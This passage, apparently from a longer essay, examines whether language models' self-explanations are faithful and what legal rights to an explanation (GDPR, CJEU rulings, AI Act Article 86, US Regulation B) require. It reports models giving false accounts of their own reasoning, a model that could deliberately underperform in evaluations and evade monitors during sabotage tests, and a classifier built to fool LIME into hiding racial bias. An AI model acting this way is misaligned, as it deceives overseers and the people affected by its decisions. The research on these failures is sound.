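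Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases explain their choices using shared ideas about why people usually choose things, without observing the actual causes. An onlooker could therefore often have given the same reasons. The shopper who praises the knit of her stockings resembles the model that describes carrying the 1. On Achinstein's account, the shopper has still explained her choice, because she believes her answer and wants the researcher to understand, but her explanation is incorrect.

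But the comparison fails in some important ways. Shared ideas about why people choose things come from experience of people and are often right. For example, someone who says she is eating because she is hungry is usually eating for that reason. When a model uses the same ideas to explain itself, it applies them to something that may work quite differently.

The shoppers also gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before its answer and can use it to reach that answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in Claude models by cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes. According to Young, they found that how much the answer depends on the text varies considerably from task to task. When the answer does depend on the text, the text is one of its causes, unlike the shopper's praise of the knit, which played no part in her choice of stockings.

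Researchers can also give a model the same question twice, with and without a hint. They can't make a shopper forget the stockings she has seen, so they have to compare groups of people, which makes it harder to say what influenced any one person.

### Do models have access to their own states?

If models can observe some of their own processing, their explanations might be better than an outside observer's. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by altering a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. He recorded the activations while a model read text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. Lindsey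 stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm", and with the best settings Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 passed such tests about 20 per cent of the time.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, the Qwen model reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its intelligible replies, and it reported none in 30 trials without an injection. But it did not name the right concept more than 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer, and 74.8 per cent of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people can tell that something unusual has happened but make up an account of what it was.

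Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect anything about their internal states as such. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed a model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases.

A model can also score highly for a simple reason. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. It was right 89.6 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent for guessing. But even before the model had any training, a simple statistical classifier could find the disturbed sentence from the activations 37.2 per cent of the time. The disturbance leaves such a plain trace that a model could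 learn to report it without being able to report much else.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components inside a model that affect whether the model reports an intervention and where it says the intervention occurred. At least some reports therefore depend on the state they describe. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour, but the model's rate of reporting that state rarely exceeded the rate in matched controls. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access "mixed", which seems fair.

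Even a reliable report of a disturbance would fall far short of explaining an answer, just as a patient can tell that she is dizzy without knowing why. To explain Maya's refusal, the model would have to identify which of many ordinary influences made the difference, even though nobody had injected one of them and so made it stand out.

### Is the model performing an explaining act?

An incorrect explanation is still an explanation, so the model's mistakes don't rule out that it is explaining something. Under Achinstein's conditions, whether it is explaining depends on what it intends and believes.

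The case against attributing an intention to the model is that it has no aims. Training adjusted its weights until its text resembled what people write, and then until graders preferred its replies. When asked a question like Maya's, it writes "We refused your application because" since such words tend to follow such questions. On this view, the model is like the actor who plays an astronomer and only says her lines.

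A defender can reply that an intention is any state that plays the right role. If a woman intends to catch a train, something in her represents catching it, guides her steps, and would guide them differently if the platform changed. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line in "habit" instead, and when they injected the concept of green, it ended the line in "green".

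So the model can have a state that represents an outcome and shapes the words leading up to it. But the outcome here is only a word, whereas an intention to explain would have to represent that Maya will understand the refusal. Researchers might look for a state that represents what she doesn't know, alter it, and see whether the explanation changes accordingly. If it did, the functional reading would have much better support than the finding about rhyme provides.

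Lindsey's work with injected concepts shows how a model may judge what it intended. He put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. Its judgement therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a person's memory of an intention might. But the model was wrong to accept the word as intentional, since Lindsey had chosen it.

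*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model that imitates human step-by-step thinking is reasoning, because the steps can produce new information. A similar argument that imitated explaining is explaining would be weaker. If imitated steps lead reliably from the premises to the right conclusion, it is hard to say what is missing from the reasoning. But on Achinstein's account, explaining also requires a state of mind, which a model that imitates the words may lack.

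Belief raises the same dispute. On a functional reading, a model believes an answer if it has a state that treats the answer as true and affects what it does accordingly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one case that fits this reading and one that doesn't. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, researchers could see it using the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it had written in its reasoning. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. Anthropic likens this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, speaking without caring whether what one says is true. A speaker who doesn't care whether an answer is correct doesn't believe that it is. So even if models have beliefs, some of the texts in which they give reasons fail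 Achinstein's belief condition.

In another test, models checked their own reasoning in a fresh session. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of the answers where people had confirmed one. The paper takes such results to suggest that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, so it may find fault too easily. Recognising a mistake later also doesn't show that the model disbelieved the step when it wrote it.

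Achinstein's remaining condition, that an explainer must intend to produce knowledge, counts against treating a chain of thought as an act of explaining. A model writes it while still working towards an answer, much as the woman at the blocked sink mutters to herself before she has one. The reasons a model gives in reply to a question fit the condition better. In the hint experiments, however, the chain of thought usually mentioned the hint and the reply usually left it out.

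We can also set aside the model's state of mind and treat its text as a product that a person may use to explain something. For Achinstein, a teacher who reads a model's description of how tides work, checks it and passes it on to her class is explaining the tides. This works less well for the bank, because an employee who explains to Maya why the model refused her has to believe what the model wrote, and he can't check it in a textbook. He needs evidence about the model, such as a record of its decisions on similar applicants.

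### Incorrect explanations as evidence

Hint experiments provide less of this evidence as models improve, because researchers have nothing to count when a model ignores the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model's explanations help someone predict how it will answer similar cases. The study used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once without the explanation and once with it.

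The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, so the explanations improved predictions for every model. The gain was much smaller for moral dilemmas (6.0 per cent on average) than for diabetes diagnosis (42.8 per cent).

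Some explanations made the predictions worse. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle can't explain the first choice, because it would have led GPT-5.2 to go straight on again. Depending on the model, between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

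Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it went from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. They see the fall as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the fall was small, so an onlooker could have supplied most of the useful information, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson said about people.

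Models made the predictions in this study. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested people, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do. Such an explanation is good evidence of the model's behavior, but it can still be incorrect. Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 is false, yet someone who had never learned to add could use it to predict Claude's answers to new sums and would nearly always be right.

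Achinstein's theory of evidence allows for this. Suppose the bank's model writes that it refused Maya because of her missed payments, and this text makes it probable that the model will refuse Tom, who has missed payments too. The text can be potential evidence that the model will refuse Tom if it is also probable that something, such as the model's training, explains both the text and his refusal. If the model does refuse him and that explanatory connection is real, the evidence is veridical. The text doesn't have to explain either refusal correctly.

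The quality of such evidence depends on what shapes the text. Mayne and colleagues studied models that had no obvious incentive to mislead anyone, and they leave open what happens when a model has one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives some reason for concern. It reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without OpenAI's monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

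These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. So the results don't show that Astra's stated reasons usually mislead people. But a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm partly because nobody can change its reading by asking, and a chain of thought that a model can adjust on request is less reliable in that respect.

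Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several AI safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI had used looped transformers in Astra. A model with this design can pass its work through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Such a model could still write Maya a fluent explanation, but she would have no chain of thought to compare it with.

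## What a legal right to an explanation requires

The bank refused Maya a loan, and she may have a legal right to an explanation. But "Why did you refuse me?" can mean several things, and an answer that satisfies the law may not answer the question she meant.

### Four demands

She may be asking any of four questions:

- What led the bank to refuse her?
- Was the bank right to refuse her?
- Does she have grounds for contesting the refusal?
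- What could she do to get a loan?

The first asks for a cause, the second for a justification, and the third for evidence that something went wrong. The fourth asks how to do something.

Under the bank's original formula, Maya's income, two missed payments and three years in her job gave her a score of 0.9, and she needed 2.0. These facts correctly explain the refusal. Suppose that one of the missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name. The explanation is still correct, because the model did receive the number 2, which lowered her score. But it doesn't help her contest the decision unless the bank also tells her which payments it counted. Correcting the mistake would raise her score by 0.5, to 1.4, so she could have good grounds for contesting the score and still not get the loan.

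An answer can also help to justify a bank's policy, or help an applicant get a loan, without explaining the bank's decision. The bank might show that customers with two missed payments default three times as often as the rest. That helps to justify its policy, but it doesn't explain Maya's refusal if a clerk turned her down because he disliked her. And if the bank would lend to her with her sister as guarantor, telling her so might get her the money without explaining her score.

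### The General Data Protection Regulation

In the European Union, the main provisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

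Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article uses the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Courts use the preamble to interpret the articles, but it doesn't create rights by itself, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

They also disagreed about who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another relies on it. The law firm Arthur Cox describes a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to deal with someone. A credit agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 by pointing out that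 the lender made the final decision.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled whether there is a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. It had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. In October 2019 an Austrian court decided that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency still gave her nothing more, and when she tried to enforce the decision,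 the city of Vienna refused, saying that the agency had already complied.

There was also reason to think the agency's account was false. The score it had sent CK indicated very good credit, but she had been refused the contract on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month. An expert appointed by another Austrian court said the agency should disclose at least the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

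That court referred the case to the CJEU, which held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not comply. The complexity of the process does not excuse the organisation from explaining it.

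In Achinstein's terms, the agency has to give an explanation that is both correct and good for CK. A formula could correctly explain her score and still fail, because the standard requires that she, and not only an expert, can understand the explanation. According to the judges, the explanation's main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision. But the article requires the agency only to explain the score, not to justify it, so the agency doesn't have to persuade her that people like her should receive low scores.

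The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. A bank could tell Maya what income or how many years in her job she would have needed, and what she would have scored with a clean payment record. That would tell her which data the formula uses and roughly how much each matters. If the bank mentioned only the higher income, the counterfactual would be true, but she wouldn't learn that her missed payments had counted against her. This would hardly meet the judges' requirement that people be able to understand which of their data the process used.

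If one of those missed payments isn't Maya's, she needs a different right. The CJEU pointed out that the opening words of Article 15 give people access to their personal data, which lets them check its accuracy. So the GDPR treats an explanation of the score separately from evidence that its inputs were wrong, though Maya may need both.

### Trade secrets and the judge

Trade secrets can limit the right, but the CJEU held that a country can't decide the matter in advance. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, if it would compromise a trade secret. An organisation that claims one must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as the list of scores might.

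This is a sensible compromise, but CK must still rely on others to check what the agency tells her. The Austrian court had worried that a right to information would be useless if companies could supply false information without anyone noticing. The CJEU requires the explanation to be true, since it must describe what the agency actually did. However, the court did not adopt the expert's list or hold that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. A judge may therefore see evidence that an explanation is correct without that evidence being shown to the person the explanation is meant for.

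### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions made by automated means, but many banks leave the final decision to an employee who looks at a score. The EU's AI Act addresses these cases. Under the Act's text, as given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system. These must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to certain systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

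Article 86 requires an explanation of the whole decision, not just the score. Suppose a loan officer saw Maya's score of 0.9, spoke to her for twenty minutes and then refused her the loan. The bank would have to explain how the model arrived at the score, how the officer used it and what else mattered to his decision.

In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by the Austrian social ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) list credit scoring among the uses Article 86 covers, except for systems that detect financial fraud. They argue that Article 86 must reach further than Article 22 of the GDPR, or it would add nothing. On their reading, it covers any use of a system's output that could by its nature substantially influence the decision. But they acknowledge that the SCHUFA ruling, by widening Article 22, removed much of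 the need for a separate right.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so the GDPR takes precedence when both would cover a case. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect.

The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should also let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as the use of biased data or a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. Recital 171 gives this some support, since it says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But the article promises only an explanation of a decision, and whether a bank validated its data properly isn't obviously a "main element" of its decision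 about Maya.

### What the Omnibus changed

It is hard to say whether Maya can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems just before they were due to apply. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that it left the Act's general starting date at 2 August 2026. Article 86 belongs to Chapter IX, which isn't among the postponed parts in the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. On the wording, then, Article 86 has applied since 2 August.

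However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, and the Omnibus postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in the same list. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. Maya could reply that the list already names credit scoring, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too but did not. Neither argument is conclusive.

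Another provision may matter more in the long run. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private banks have no such deadline. Read literally, the provision would let a bank that keeps its old scoring system avoid Article 86 indefinitely. The bank would still have to comply with the GDPR. The European Commission has also proposed changes to that law, but according to the law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect.

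### Specific reasons in American law

Americans have had a right to reasons for much longer, though only for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons. It isn't enough to say that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the necessary score, statements that come close to restating the refusal.

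The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that a lender using a scoring system must cite factors the system actually scored, but needn't explain how or why they counted against her. The lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. It must cite a factor such as the age of her car even if the connection with creditworthiness isn't clear to her.

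So American law, like the GDPR, requires an explanation rather than a justification, but it puts less weight on whether the applicant understands it. The lender must give specific reasons that actually contributed to its decision. If it does, it has complied even if Maya can't see why the age of her car matters.

The commentary also allows different ways of choosing the principal reasons. A lender may compare an applicant with all applicants, or with those who only just passed, and cite the factors on which she falls furthest below their average. As with Shapley values, the choice affects the result. Compared with the average applicant, Maya loses most for missed payments and next most for income. Suppose that people who only just pass earn 40 thousand on average, have missed 0.2 payments and have been in their jobs for five years. Compared with them, she loses

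0.5 × (2 − 0.2) = 0.9 for missed payments and 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.2 for years in her job,

and nothing for income. If the bank gives two reasons, the second is her income on one method and her time in the job on the other. Both letters are correct, but neither method requires the bank to tell her which comparison it made.

The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that lenders who rely on an approximation of their model must be able to check its accuracy. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the closest item on a sample form if that isn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects in May 2025, so a lender would have to check whether a particular circular still stands. But the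 circulars only interpreted the law, and the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which make no exception for complex models.

### Would testing protect people better?

Some critics think legislators have chosen the wrong remedy. In 2017 the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation puts the burden on individuals, who seldom have the time or expertise to use it. CK's case supports them. More than five years after an Austrian court found that she hadn't received enough information about her score, she was still waiting for the CJEU to say what the agency had to tell her.

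Explanations can also mislead. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a model that discriminates by race when it assesses real people but not when it assesses the artificial cases that LIME generates. LIME's explanations then cited harmless features instead of race. If a bank lets a language model write its letters, the stated reasons may have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

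Even correct explanations of individual decisions may not reveal that the decisions disadvantage one group. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally good repayment prospects apply to a bank, which approves 700 of the men and 600 of the women. The difference arises because the bank gives points for years in the same job, and more of the women have taken time off to care for children. Each woman it refuses could receive a true letter citing her short time in the job, but no single letter would reveal the pattern. An auditor with all the records could find it, then test whether the bank could predict defaults just as accurately without considering years in the job. If it could, using that factor would be hard to justify.

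This is a strong argument for audits but a weaker one for abolishing explanations. An audit might show that a model is accurate and treats men and women equally, while Maya's file still contains somebody else's missed payment. Results for thousands of applicants don't show why the bank refused her, or whether it used the right information. An official could check her file and tell her it was correct, but she would have no way to add anything the official didn't know. People can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand, which is why the CJEU connected the right to an explanation with the right to contest.

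The two remedies also depend on each other. A false explanation may look like a true one, so someone has to test whether the model works as the company claims. The list of scores that the expert wanted in CK's case would have allowed such a test on a small scale. Auditors, in turn, can use complaints from people who have received explanations to decide where to look.

### Simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, we should use models that people can understand directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She pointed out that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be the model itself. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and people may not know which ones.

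She also denied that simpler models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or missed payments. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a county in Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret.

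Her argument about explanations is strongest for those that claim to describe a whole model. An explanation of one decision doesn't have to cover every case, and a counterfactual about Maya can be true even if the model is too complicated for anyone to read. But the company still has to choose which counterfactual to give her, whereas with a simple formula she could work out all of them. That is a good reason to prefer a simple model when it predicts as well as a complicated one. This matters less for images or long documents, where opaque models often predict much better.

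Simplicity doesn't justify a decision either. A 19-year-old man with no previous offences can see at once that his age and sex are why the list of rules from Florida predicts he will be arrested. He may think no court should hold these against him, and he can do nothing about the prediction except wait until he is 21.

A simple model can still be kept secret. CK's problem may have had little to do with complexity, since the agency claimed to have used only equal weights. She couldn't understand her score because the agency wouldn't tell her how it had applied those weights, and because the score it sent her didn't match the one that lost her the contract.
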